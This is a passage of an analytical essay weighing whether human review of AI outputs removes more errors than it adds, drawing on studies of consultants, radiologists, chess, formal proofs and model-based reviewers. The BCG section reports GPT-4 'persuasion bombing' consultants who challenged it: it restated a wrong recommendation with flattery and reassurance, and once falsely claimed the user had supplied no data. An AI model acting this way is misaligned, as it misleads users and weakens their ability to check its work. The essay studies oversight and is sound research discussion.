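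Most participants were early in their careers. Across all three groups, people who had been at BCG for a year or less were about 12 percentage points less likely to find the right brand. This suggests that experience helps with the case itself, but it doesn't show that experience protects people from bad advice.

### How the consultants used GPT-4, and what happened when they challenged it

The company's platform recorded the conversations that the 244 consultants who had GPT-4 held with it during the brand case. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) sorted these consultants into three groups by how they had worked.

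About 14 per cent of the consultants did the analysis themselves and used GPT-4 for specific tasks. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one who asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. This group chose the right brand most often.

A further 60 per cent worked in a constant back-and-forth with the model, giving it pieces of the analysis, objecting to its answers and asking it to check its work. Some of them accepted a wrong answer because GPT-4's arguments for it sounded so confident.

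The remaining 27 per cent handed more or less the whole job to GPT-4. Of these, 44 per cent submitted its output unchanged, or about one in eight of all the consultants who had the model. These were skilled people who knew their firm was assessing them.

The consultants chose how to work, so those who used GPT-4 sparingly and did the analysis themselves may have been more accurate because they were better analysts. Researchers would have to assign people to a way of working at random to learn whether using GPT-4 sparingly improves accuracy.

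Steven Randazzo and several of the same colleagues then examined 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who had tried to validate GPT-4's output, Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. When a consultant questioned the recommendation, GPT-4 typically repeated it with more statistics and detail. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, praised the consultant's observations and promised to be transparent, but recommended the same brand. After further objections, it used a wider mix of arguments and reassurance. In one reply it apologised for "the confusion" and claimed that the consultant had not supplied any financial data.

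The researchers call this "persuasion bombing", which suggests a strategy. A simpler explanation is that developers had trained GPT-4 on human approval, which Wen and colleagues found can make a model's wrong answers more convincing. Either way, asking the model whether it was sure was a poor test of its answer.

Walsh quotes one of the researchers, Hila Lifshitz, as saying that the "entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". That claim goes well beyond the evidence. A classification of GPT-4's replies does not measure how many consultants gave in to them, and the study covers one case and one model from 2023. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, also notes the model's age and doubts that the case has a correct answer. If it doesn't, GPT-4 was only defending a reasonable opinion. This second objection is not very convincing, because 84.5 per cent of the consultants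 working without AI chose the same brand out of three, although the designers did decide what counted as correct.

Jo had much more success with a follow-up question about the car wash, which pointed to the one fact that made the answer impossible. A consultant who only vaguely senses that the recommendation is off has no such fact to point to, and is more likely to ask for a justification, which a language model can nearly always produce. The researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat makes sense because a consultant who goes back to the interview notes may find the decisive fact there.

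### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, traces the term to aviation research. Medical researchers have tested this bias more directly than the BCG experiment did, by deciding in advance which advice would be wrong.

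In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had actually prepared the suggestions themselves. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, where 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 is intermediate, and 4 and 5 suggest cancer. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to establish trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

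*Automation Bias in Mammography* reports that very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion they were given was right, but only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. On a measure of how far radiologists followed suggestions that were too high, the inexperienced averaged 4.0, the moderately experienced 2.4 and the very experienced 1.2.

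Experience mattered more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study of brain scans. Nine readers each examined 20 cases for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, once with AI and once without. Some of the AI's markings were false alarms, such as a harmless widening at the root of an artery that looked like an aneurysm. When such a marking was present, inexperienced readers were much less likely to rate the scan as unremarkable, while very experienced readers' ratings did not change.

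The table compares these results with the brand case. The last column uses the same calculation as before to give the share of correct answers that people lost when the advice was wrong. For the aneurysm study, "correct" means the reader rated the scan as unremarkable.

| | Correct in the comparison condition (%) | Correct with wrong advice (%) | Share of correct answers lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
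| Consultants, GPT-4 | 84.5 | 70.6 | 16 |
| Consultants, GPT-4 and overview | 84.5 | 60.0 | 29 |
| Mammograms, inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 | 75 |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 | 69 |
| Mammograms, very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 | 45 |
| Aneurysms, inexperienced | 63.3 | 23.3 | 63 |
| Aneurysms, moderately experienced | 60.0 | 46.7 | 22 |
| Aneurysms, very experienced | 63.3 | 63.3 | 0 |

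The radiologists reading mammograms look far more suggestible than the consultants, but part of the difference comes from how the studies were set up. The consultants were compared with people who had no AI, while the radiologists were compared with themselves when the AI's suggestion was right. Right suggestions may have helped the radiologists, so some of the drop in their performance when the suggestion was wrong may come from losing that help. Every radiologist also saw the suggestions, whereas a consultant could decide not to ask the AI.

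The aneurysm study compares readers with and without AI, but it divides nine readers into three levels of experience, so the result for each level depends on very few people. That is too little evidence to conclude that experts are immune to false alarms, especially since very experienced radiologists lost nearly half of their correct answers in the mammogram study.

The choice of comparison matters for language models too. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out a randomised trial of automation bias in physicians who make diagnoses with ChatGPT-4o. The physicians have AI training and are free to ignore the model, and the trial compares erroneous recommendations with error-free ones, as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* explains. That comparison can isolate the harm caused by errors, but it cannot show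 whether the physicians would do better without the model. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation with doctors in training, and counts an answer as automation bias when it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. Some doctors would have made the same mistake alone, so this count is informative only when compared with their unaided answers.

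None of these experiments reproduces the conditions of a clinic. A hospital would soon stop using a tool that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40, and doctors who saw it fail that often might learn to distrust it. But rarer errors are harder to notice, and a radiologist who has used a tool successfully for months has more reason to trust it than one who has seen ten correct suggestions. These figures could be too high or too low for everyday practice.

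The errors in the scans were also plausible, since neighbouring BI-RADS categories have no sharp boundary between them and a harmless widening of an artery resembles an aneurysm. These results are therefore weak evidence of how often a radiologist would accept a gross error, such as a report of a broken rib on an X-ray of a hand. They do show that professional qualifications alone do not make somebody a reliable reviewer of subtle errors in their own field.

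### Whether the frontier has moved

Dell'Acqua and colleagues write that the frontier "is jagged, but it is not fixed", and that any task may move inside it when a developer releases a new model. The paper came out in 2026, but all its results come from the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April 2023, so they cannot show how far the frontier has moved since then.

A current model might well solve the brand case, which mainly requires comparing figures with interviews. The result would be hard to interpret, though, because the paper's appendix describes the task and a newer model may have been trained on that description. A fair test would need new cases of the same kind and consultants to attempt them.

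Other evidence, such as the rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3, leaves little doubt that AI systems have become more capable, but it is much less clear that their abilities have become more uniform across tasks. Even the best agent failed most of Surge AI's tax assignments at a time when the leading models could solve research-level problems in mathematics.

There is also reason to expect the frontier to stay uneven. In a 2025 blog post that Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote, Karpathy argued that training on problems with checkable answers makes a model's abilities "spike" in the areas around those problems. It is hard to check automatically whether someone has drawn the right conclusion from an offhand remark in an interview, so developers have fewer ways to train models in this skill.

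Newer studies suggest that people still struggle to correct for AI errors when using models more recent than GPT-4. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed difficult blood disorders, saw a language model's answer and tried again. When the answer was biased, their second attempt was often no better than the first and sometimes worse. Showing them the model's written reasoning before a third attempt did not reduce the effect. The physicians tended to rate these answers neutrally or negatively, so some seem to have doubted them but still been unable to reach a better diagnosis. The direction of the effect is clearer than its size, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 6 to nearly 5,900.

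*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* is a randomised study of a voice assistant that suggested diagnoses while the doctor was talking to the patient. It also reports a sign of overreliance, but it describes the opposite problem as well. In an earlier randomised study, GPT-4 did well on written cases by itself, but physicians who had access to it did not reason significantly better than physicians with conventional resources. Telling doctors to be more sceptical of AI could reduce overreliance but worsen the opposite problem.

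Warnings about what an AI assistant does badly go out of date as models' abilities change. A firm that learned in 2023 not to use GPT-4 for cases with misleading spreadsheets would have to test each new model, because the old model's weaknesses don't reliably predict the new one's.

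## Whether review gains more than it loses

The fifth premise of the argument is that the errors reviewers catch outweigh their wrong overrides and the time they spend. A reviewer can catch most of a system's gross errors and still make its output worse, because an accurate system gives many more correct answers than wrong ones, and the reviewer can wrongly override any of the correct ones.

### The arithmetic of review

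Let *e* be the AI's error rate and *g* the share of its errors that are gross. Let *dg* be the chance that the reviewer corrects a gross error, *ds* the chance that the reviewer corrects a subtle one, and *f* the share of the AI's correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The number of errors that review removes per decision is then

*e*[*g* · *dg* + (1 − *g*) · *ds*] − (1 − *e*) · *f*.

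The net benefit of human review is the number of errors the reviewer corrects minus the number the reviewer adds. If this is negative, the organisation would make fewer mistakes without the reviewer.

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 9,800 are correct, 180 are subtle errors and 20 are gross errors. In a full review, the reviewer corrects 80 per cent of the gross errors and 5 per cent of the subtle ones, and wrongly overrides 0.5 per cent of the correct decisions. In a sanity check, the reviewer corrects the same share of gross errors and no subtle ones, but wrongly overrides only 0.05 per cent of the correct decisions.

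| | Full review | Sanity check |
|---|---|---|
| Gross errors corrected | 16 | 16 |
| Subtle errors corrected | 9 | 0 |
| Wrong overrides | 49 | 5 |
| Errors remaining (200 without review) | 224 | 189 |
| Share of overrides in which the AI was wrong (%) | 34 | 77 |

Full review adds about twice as many errors as it removes, even though the reviewer leaves 99.5 per cent of the correct decisions alone. The sanity check removes about 11 more errors than it adds. Full review leads to about 53 more overrides than the sanity check, and only nine of those correct an error.

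This count treats all errors as equally bad. If a gross error is ten times as bad as any other, the 16 gross errors count as 160 ordinary ones, and full review also reduces total harm, by the equivalent of 120 ordinary errors. In this example, full review reduces harm whenever a gross error is more than two and a half times as bad as an ordinary one. The sanity check still does better, with a reduction of 155. Both kinds of review catch the same gross errors, so giving those errors more weight can't make full review the better choice. Full review would be better only if subtle errors were about five times as bad as wrong overrides.

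Reviewers also have to be paid. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, paid radiologists about $10 per patient for readings that took 2.8 minutes on average. At that price, a full review of 10,000 cases would cost $100,000. A ten-second sanity check of each case would cost about $6,000 at the same rate per minute, or roughly $540 for each error removed on balance. That is worth paying to prevent a tenfold overdose, but not a bad film recommendation.

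### When an override is justified

Let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong about a case, given everything the reviewer can see, including the AI's answer. Suppose that the reviewer's answer is right whenever the AI's is wrong. If leaving an error in place costs *L* and a wrong override costs *C*, the reviewer should override when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If the suspected error would do as much harm as a wrong override, overriding the AI is justified only when the AI is more likely to be wrong than right. If the error would do ten times as much harm, a 10 per cent chance that the AI is wrong is enough.

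Even reviewers who judge their own reliability well will find it hard to know *p*. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, studied yes-or-no decisions made by combining the predictions of two or more judges. They assumed that every judge is calibrated, so that if a judge gives many cases a 95 per cent chance of "yes", 95 per cent of them are "yes". They proved that any fixed rule for combining such predictions will in some situations do worse than the least accurate judge, unless it essentially always follows the same judge. This applies to averaging the predictions, taking a majority vote and following whichever judge is most confident.

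Suppose a reviewer is 95 per cent confident in each of 1,000 judgments and is right in 950 of them. The AI agrees with the reviewer in 940 cases, and both are right every time. They disagree in the other 60, and the reviewer is right in only ten of these. The reviewer's confidence is accurate over all 1,000 cases but far too high in the 60 disagreements, which are the only cases where the reviewer would override the AI.

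The theorem has an exception for a judge who is certain. A calibrated judge who gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1 is always right, so another judge's opinion could not change the answer. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest letting one party make the decisions and having the other override only "obvious mistakes", which is close to a sanity check. This gives theoretical support for limiting reviewers to clear mistakes, but real reviewers are never perfectly calibrated and sometimes feel certain when they are wrong.

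The theorem is also only about what a rule can guarantee, so it does not show that combining judgements usually fails. It assumes that nobody knows how the judges' errors are related. An organisation can learn this by keeping the record of past disagreements that Elga's rule requires, and can then estimate *p* for each kind of disagreement.

### Experiments on people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

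When the AI alone was better than people, as in the fifth premise, adding people reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46 standard deviations.

| | AI alone (%) | People alone (%) | People with AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73 | 55 | 69 |
| Identifying birds | 73 | 81 | 90 |

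Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but they did not test it directly. They also found that showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

This is strong evidence against full review by the weaker judge. It is much weaker evidence about sanity checks, because in more than 95 per cent of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output and was free to change it for any reason. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance, with a small gain over the better of the two working alone that could be due to chance. The experiments also mostly scored average performance, so a person who prevented one disaster and spoiled two trivial answers would count as a net loss.

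### What happens when doctors reject the AI's answer

Two medical studies reported enough detail to show how often overrides were right. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) analysed a trial in which 22 doctors looked for early cancer in videos of the oesophagus, the tube from the throat to the stomach. All the patients had Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer.

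The published table covers 1,034 assessments that doctors made first without AI and then with it. The AI was right in 880 of them (85 per cent), while the doctors were right in 69 per cent before they saw its output and 74 per cent afterwards. Their final answer was right in 55 of the 154 cases where the AI was wrong, but wrong in 165 of the 880 where it was right. So when their final answer differed from the AI's, the AI was wrong only 25 per cent of the time.

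In all but 11 of those 165 wrong overrides, the doctor kept an initial diagnosis that was wrong. In later interviews, the doctors often could not give a specific reason for disregarding the AI and said that it "did not feel right".

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) gave 13 doctors 100 photographs of diseased ears. The doctors diagnosed the ears on their own, then again three months later with the answers of an AI that was 95 per cent accurate on the main diagnosis. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of the 1,300 assessments. In the second round, they accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these cases and were right 96 per cent of the time. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right only 32 per cent of the time. The most junior doctors were right in 17 per cent of their rejections, compared with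 42 per cent for professors and 47 per cent for senior residents.

The doctors improved a great deal, and the junior ones went from 54 to 87 per cent accuracy. But all three groups, including the professors at 90 per cent, remained less accurate than the AI. If the doctors had copied its answers, they would have made about half as many mistakes.

We can use both studies to fill in most of the formula. Neither separates gross errors from subtle ones, so the second column below gives the share of all AI errors that the doctors corrected. The figures for the ear study are estimates from its published totals.

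| | AI error rate (%) | AI errors corrected (%) | Correct AI answers overridden (%) | Errors removed per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, full review | 2 | 12.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Example, sanity check | 2 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Barrett's oesophagus | 15 | 36 | 19 | −10.6 |
| Ear disease | 5 | 51 | 8 | −4.9 |

The doctors corrected a much larger share of the AI's errors than the reviewer in the example does, but they lost far more by overriding correct answers. In the ear study, 33 of the lost answers were cases where the doctor had originally agreed with the AI and been right, then gave a different answer three months later. Yi and colleagues think these changes reflect ordinary inconsistency. Reviewers who judge every case themselves will add some random errors, even if they aren't biased against the AI.

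Both sets of cases were also harder to judge than a doctor's normal mix. Half of the oesophagus videos showed abnormal tissue, and the ear photographs included no healthy ears. Everyday work includes many easy cases, so doctors would probably override fewer correct answers there.

### Which inputs have been measured

The numbers in the worked example are illustrative. Researchers routinely measure a system's error rate, and the two medical studies show how often doctors in a full review override correct answers. Detection rates for gross and subtle errors come mostly from small experiments. In Matzen and colleagues' shape task alone, the rates for errors that are easy to check range from 33 to 97 per cent. Hardly anyone has measured what share of a system's errors in ordinary use are gross.

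None of the team experiments described here tested a sanity check, in which reviewers leave every answer alone unless it contains a clear mistake, so the rate of wrong overrides under that instruction is unknown. The fifth premise depends heavily on this rate. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, the sanity check removes more errors than it adds only if the reviewer wrongly overrides fewer than about one correct answer in 600, and the doctors in the ear study overrode about one in 13.

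That standard may still be realistic. If reviewers are allowed to reject an answer only because it contains an impossible quantity or contradicts itself, they will have no grounds to reject most correct answers. The doctors, by contrast, were judging pictures on which experts can disagree. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning the same outputs to no review, full review or a sanity check with a short list of permitted grounds for rejection, then counting both the gross errors caught and the correct answers lost.

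The sanity check in the example also stops reducing the total number of errors if the reviewer catches less than a quarter of the gross errors, or if only about 3 per cent of the AI's errors are gross. If gross errors do ten times as much harm as other errors, the check is worthwhile even when the reviewer catches only 2.5 per cent of them, not counting the reviewer's time.

### Radiologists and the division of cases

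Agarwal and colleagues examined why doctors gain so little from an accurate program. They had 227 professional radiologists estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. In parts of the experiment, the radiologists also saw the AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, who had the clinical history, as correct.

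The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists' own estimates closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and fell when the AI was uncertain.

In Agarwal and colleagues' model, two mistakes explain this. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own. They also treated the two estimates as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

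The second mistake can be serious. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a condition, and the radiologist and the AI both notice the same faint shadow, which raises the probability to 30 per cent. The probability should stay at 30 per cent, because there is only one shadow. A radiologist who counts it twice multiplies the odds by 3.86 a second time and gets 62 per cent, wrongly concluding that the patient probably has the condition.

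The clinical history did reduce the radiologists' average deviation from the standard, by 4 per cent, so they had useful information that the program lacked, as in Meehl's example of the broken leg. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that ideal use of both the AI's and the radiologist's assessments would have been more accurate than 86 per cent of the radiologists.

Since the radiologists did not combine the information well, the researchers calculated the best way to divide the cases between them and the AI. They found that either the AI or a radiologist should decide most cases alone, depending on the AI's score. For one common finding, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should be involved in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. The most accurate division also saved $4.90 of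 radiologists' time per patient compared with having them read every case.

This is good evidence against having a doctor review every AI prediction, at least for a program that outputs probabilities. But dividing cases by the AI's score does not replace a sanity check, because the AI would decide the cases it is confident about without review, including any it gets grossly wrong.

### Doctors with language models

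Several trials have given doctors a language model instead of an image classifier. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases using their usual resources with or without GPT-4. The score covered the diagnosis, the reasoning behind it and the proposed next steps. The median was 74 per cent for physicians without GPT-4, 76 per cent for physicians with it, and 92 per cent for GPT-4 alone.

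The physicians could ask the chatbot whatever they liked rather than review a finished answer, while the researchers had carefully refined the prompt they used to test the model alone. Some of the gap may therefore come from the physicians' prompts rather than from their rejecting good advice. The comparison is also small, since the model answered only six cases, three times each. Goh and colleagues warn against using the result to justify diagnosis without a physician, because clinicians had already selected and summarised the information in the cases.

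Structuring how clinicians and AI work together seems to help. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI each assessed the case independently. The AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each point. Clinicians averaged 85 per cent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 per cent when it gave its opinion second, compared with 75 per cent for clinicians with their usual resources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent. Its lead over the clinicians who worked with it was not statistically significant, so the trial does not show that they made its answers worse, but it gives no sign that they improved them either.

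Other trials mainly compare doctors who have a model with doctors who don't. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how to treat patients, and those with GPT-4 scored higher. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that physicians' accuracy in radiology rose by 5 percentage points with a model's standard advice and by 2.5 with a list of possible diagnoses, but neither gain was significant. Such results can show that doctors benefit from AI, but to test the fifth premise, researchers have to compare doctors who use AI with the AI alone.

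### How human help became less useful in chess

People have worked with machines that outperform them for longer in chess than in medicine. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The next year, Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults a chess program (an engine) and decides on the moves. In 2005, two American amateurs using several ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and engines. They beat teams that included grandmasters, and human-engine teams also did better than engines alone. Many people took this as proof that a person with a machine would outperform the machine alone.

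At that time, a human player could still improve on an engine's play. Engines calculated well but sometimes misjudged long-term plans or blocked positions, and a person who knew this could steer the game or compare several engines' suggestions.

In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, draws have come to dominate the top events as engines have improved. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, a leading player recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship, in the 1960s, with twelve more wins than losses. The same player won a North American tournament as late as 1996 with nine more wins than losses, when publicly available engines were still too weak to matter much. Players now routinely use far stronger engines. When a world cup final in a variant with shuffled starting positions ended in June 2026, it took an additional tie-break to decide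 the winner. KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* reports that players who ran out of time had "significantly disturbed" the results.

These events are weaker evidence than they may appear, because both sides have engines. The draws show that one player with an engine rarely beats another, which might only mean that chess is a draw when both sides play well. To measure what the person adds, teams would have to play against the same engines running alone. Still, if people regularly found better moves than their engines, the best of them would probably win much more often.

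Under the formula, a reviewer can go from useful to harmful without getting worse at the job if the system's error rate falls. In the worked example, full review removes more errors than it adds only while the system's error rate is above 3.8 per cent, and a sanity check only while it is above 0.6 per cent. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the system makes one gross error in 10,000 decisions. Over those decisions, the sanity check catches 0.8 of an error on average and adds five. A gross error would have to do more than six times as much harm as a wrong override for the check to be worthwhile, even if the reviewer worked for free.

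This may happen more slowly in other fields than in chess. A chess player has no information about the position that the engine lacks, whereas the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study could use a clinical history that the program did not have.

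## Whether machine checks can replace the human

The sixth premise is that no cheaper check catches the same gross errors as a human sanity check. If it is false, a machine might do the same job for less money, even where the human check removes more errors than it adds.

### Fixed rules

The simplest check is a rule that somebody writes in advance and a program applies to every output. A hospital can set a maximum dose for each drug and have its software hold any prescription above it. An accounts program can add up the items on an invoice and compare the sum with the stated total. The program checks the ten-thousandth output the same way as the first, so unlike a person, it doesn't start to miss errors when they become rare.

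Automated rules can replace the reviewer for some of the permitted grounds for rejection. A computer is at least as good as a person at spotting an impossible quantity or a total that doesn't add up, so the sixth premise is false for these errors.

A rule only catches the errors its author thought of, and limits on quantities are often too crude. Suppose the correct dose of a drug ranges from 5 to 80 units, depending on the patient. A limit of 80 lets through a tenfold overdose that turns 5 units into 50. A limit of 40 stops that overdose but also holds every correct prescription above 40 for a person to review. A limit based on each patient's usual dose would work better, if the record contains it.

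Nobody would have written a rule in advance that caught the advice to walk to the car wash. Once the failure was famous, a developer could have added a rule that the car must be at the car wash, but that rule would not have covered the question about having new tyres fitted.

### Formal proofs

Formal verification is the strictest check of this type. A person or a model writes a claim and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones. This can catch errors that no human reviewer would notice.

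A formal proof guarantees correctness only relative to its specification, as *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) points out, and somebody has to translate the original claim into the formal language. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that a continuous function on a certain kind of set reaches a maximum. The correct translation says that there is a point where the function is at least as high as at every other point. If the translator swaps the order of "there is a point" and "for every point", the statement says only that for every point there is some point at least as high, which is trivially true because each point is as high as itself. According to the paper, current translation programs accept both versions.

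Proofs that contain errors are harder to translate accurately. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small mistake that Lean would not accept, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and the system corrected it during translation instead of flagging it.

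Software can detect some bad translations. If a problem has only one answer and Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the formal statement must be wrong. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) tested 626 problems and found proofs of two different answers for 5.4 per cent of the statements. The true share of bad translations could be higher, because the provers proved at least one answer for only 46 per cent of the statements.

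Most requests to a chatbot have no formal specification to check the answer against. If a car owner asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, a model could give a valid proof that walking uses less fuel, but someone would still have to notice that the owner wants the car washed.

### Asking the same model again

An operator can also ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer. Hägele and colleagues found that this removes occasional slips but not errors that the model repeats. Voting therefore works best when a model's wrong answers differ from one another.

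Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compares two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 with reasoning mode on and off, keeping everything else about the model the same. The probability that two wrong answers to the same question matched was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on one set of maths problems, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Reasoning also reduced the number of questions the model got wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On those maths problems, voting captured about a quarter of the possible improvement with or without reasoning. Voting is therefore still useful for reasoning models, but it is less likely to expose their remaining errors.

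An operator could instead treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. Althoubi describes a 2025 experiment by Tan and colleagues that tested this with fifteen answers per question. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, their detector rated the wrong one as more suspicious 88 per cent of the time when the model's errors varied, but only 46 per cent of the time when all the answers made the same error. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The detector could hardly have done better on repeated errors, because a model's answers agree just as much when it repeats an error as when it is consistently right.

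### A second model as reviewer

A second model is the machine check closest to a human reviewer. It can read any output and flag anything in it, so it could in principle catch an absurdity that nobody anticipated. How much it adds depends on whether it misses the same errors as the other checks.

Suppose two checkers each miss a share *m* of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The share that both miss is

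*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

If each misses 10 per cent, the results are as follows.

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0 |
| 0.07 | 1.6 |
| 0.56 | 6.0 |
| 1 (identical) | 10.0 |

The two middle correlations come from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who had models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Although they come from different companies, the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For *n* judges, the equivalent number of independent judges is

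*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

which makes these three worth only 1.4. The correlation of 0.07 is the average between leading models and small open ones. These are errors of preference between two answers, so the table does not estimate how many gross errors a pair of models would miss.

One could therefore pair a strong model with a weak one. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the group went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent, but the three models from different companies did better on their own, at 93.3 per cent. On a second dataset, the mixed group was the most accurate. Using a less accurate human reviewer involves the same trade-off, because the reviewer's errors may be more independent but are also more frequent.

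Other panels of models gain little from their size. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three models beat the best single model by 0.06 percentage points, and letting models debate made their verdicts worse.

Models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong options at random. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers. Some of this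 agreement may not be unique to machines, because exam writers choose tempting wrong options and people fall for them too. The study did not compare the models with people on these questions.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models, with a measure that corrects for accuracy. They also had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. Each was more lenient towards models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67 per cent of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored 51 per cent on a multiple-choice version of the test and the small Qwen model 41.

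This is good evidence that a second model is a less independent check than it appears. But none of these studies measured gross errors separately, and checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Jo's follow-up question suggests that a model that tells the owner to walk to the car wash may still identify the problem if someone asks whether the plan would get the car clean. An operator could ask such a question about every output without knowing which ones are wrong.

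### Machine reviewers of computer code

The best evidence for machine reviewers comes from programming. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to criticise code. Contractors planted bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written, making them subtle enough that an existing critic would sometimes miss them. The trained critic caught many more of these bugs than other contractors, although these reviewers typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about fifty minutes on each program.

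The critic also reported more trivial or non-existent problems than people did. People working with the critic reported fewer of these than the critic alone, but more than people working without it. Each false report could lead to a wrong override, so counting only the bugs it caught overstates the critic's value.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a human had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When the critic objected to an answer, a second person who saw the objection lowered the rating substantially in 24 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent when a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without the critic's help. Part of the difference arises because the first figure covers only answers the critic had flagged, but flagging answers for review is itself useful.

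Critics have improved. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested them on real bugs from the histories of 98 public software projects. The critic reviewed a proposed change without being told that it contained a bug, and only its first five comments counted. Claude Opus 5 did best, finding 71.9 per cent of the bugs, up from 47.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 about five months earlier.

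The model found 79.6 per cent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change went in, and 64.2 per cent of those that came to light only afterwards. These figures can't show whether the model is better than human reviewers, because the reviewers had caught every bug in the first group and none in the second. But they do support using both, since the model found most of the bugs that reviewers had missed and failed to find about a fifth of those they had caught.

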